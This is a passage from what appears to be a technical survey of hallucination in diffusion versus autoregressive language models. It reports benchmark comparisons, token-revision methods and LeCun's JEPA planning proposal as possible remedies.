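If the answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral, the model might fill in "Basil" first, which would make "Mos" an unlikely opening. Later words can thus directly influence earlier ones. But in this procedure, the model can't change a token it has kept, just as an autoregressive model can't. *OSCAR* (Shah, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong token filled in early can mislead the model about the words on both sides of it. Diffusion changes the order in which a model commits to tokens, but the model can take a token back only in versions that allow revision.

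Guo and Tan (2026), in *Lost in Diffusion*, compared hallucination in two pairs of models before instruction tuning. They paired LLaDA-8B with Llama 3 8B, which is similar in design and size. They paired Dream-7B with Qwen2.5-7B, which is a closer match because Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights.

| Model | Type | Wrong, when it answered short questions | Supported claims in long answers | Treated made-up names as real |
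|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Autoregressive | 85.9% | 40.8% | 73.4% |
| LLaDA-8B | Diffusion | 95.1% | 27.1% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Autoregressive | 89.1% | 37.6% | 94.1% |
| Dream-7B | Diffusion | 92.5% | 34.5% | 98.5% |

The diffusion model did worse on every measure in both pairs, though the gaps were smaller in the better-matched pair. Dream declined 27% of the short questions and Qwen declined 18%. Dream answered about 67% of all the short questions wrongly, compared with about 73% for Qwen. Its error rate on the questions it attempted was still higher than Qwen's because it gave fewer right answers.

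The results after instruction tuning were mixed. LLaDA2.0-mini, a diffusion model with 16 billion parameters, treated 39% of made-up names as real, compared with 80% for the autoregressive model it came from. However, nearly half its refusals contained the same stock phrase, so it may just have learned to decline more often. On short factual questions, the two models had almost the same error rate, about 90%. In long answers, 95% of the tuned Dream model's claims were supported, but it made only 23 claims across the whole test, compared with 13,281 for the tuned Qwen model.

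Guo and Tan raised the number of passes from 128 to 1,024 for two untuned diffusion models. Dream's long answers improved steadily, but the extra passes did not help LLaDA. Guo and Tan attribute LLaDA's result to the model filling in most of its text from left to right anyway.

Filling in later positions early also caused a new kind of error. Dream sometimes placed a number or a programming keyword far ahead, then wrote text that led up to it instead of answering the question. People who examined a sample of faulty outputs found such shifts of topic in 58% of Dream's and 38% of LLaDA's. This is like snowballing in reverse, because the model generates earlier text to fit later text that it can't change.

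Two narrower comparisons favored different types of model. In *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026), a diffusion model called Dimple described pictures, and 19.6% of the objects it mentioned were not in them. An autoregressive model trained on the same data did substantially better. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) found that models based on LLaDA stayed closer to reference texts than the autoregressive models it tested, which often drifted off topic. It warns against generalizing this result to all models of either type.

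Some newer diffusion models can replace tokens they have already placed, but Guo and Tan did not test them. The best evidence on revision comes from Shah and colleagues, who added this ability to LLaDA and Dream without retraining them. Their method generates eight versions of an answer, filling in the positions in a different random order each time. It then masks the positions where the versions differ most, about a fifth of the tokens, and has the model fill them in again. On a benchmark that marks hallucinated passages, the number of such passages fell by about 41%. On question answering, LLaDA's score for overlap with the right answers rose from 62.9 to 69.0. The procedure took about 1.3 times as long as generating a single answer.

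This suggests that some false statements depend on which tokens the model commits to first. But the program also gave the model relevant Wikipedia passages during revision, and these may account for part of the improvement. At 9% to 20% of the hallucinated positions, all eight versions contained the same error, so the program had no basis for revising it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that revision can't help when the model hasn't learned the fact.

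### LeCun's alternative

LeCun, who rejected autoregressive models because he argued that their errors compound, proposed a more radical change in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). One network turns the current situation into an abstract representation, and another predicts the representation of what will follow. Training reduces the distance between this prediction and the representation of what actually follows. The system can therefore ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the exact wording of a reply.

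The proposed system then chooses its actions by optimisation:

$$(a_1,\dots,a_n)=\arg\min_{a_1,\dots,a_n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}C(s_{t+1}),\qquad s_{t+1}=P(s_t,a_t)$$

$P$ predicts the next representation $s_{t+1}$ from the current one and an action $a_t$, and $C$ measures how undesirable a predicted state is. This method searches explicitly over whole sequences of actions. A system that wrote this way would choose what to state before choosing any words.

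Researchers have mostly built this for video and robots. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model with about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of video, then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The model could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects by searching for actions whose predicted result was close to a picture of the goal. These experiments measured success at physical tasks, so they provide no direct evidence about false statements.

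Work on language has adopted only part of the proposal. *LLM-JEPA* (Huang, LeCun and Balestriero, 2025) fine-tuned existing language models to predict the representation of a piece of code from that of its description. Accuracy improved on several tasks, but the models kept the next-token loss and still wrote from left to right. *VL-JEPA* (Chen, Shukor and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, since its model predicts the representation of an answer and turns it into words only when needed. On tests that included questions about whether an object is in a picture, the model did about as well as older models that write token by token.

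Choosing statements by optimisation would also require a cost function $C$ that is low for true statements and high for false ones. For a robot, the cost can be the distance to a picture of the goal, but a model answering a question about a senator's education is not given the right answer to compare its statements with.
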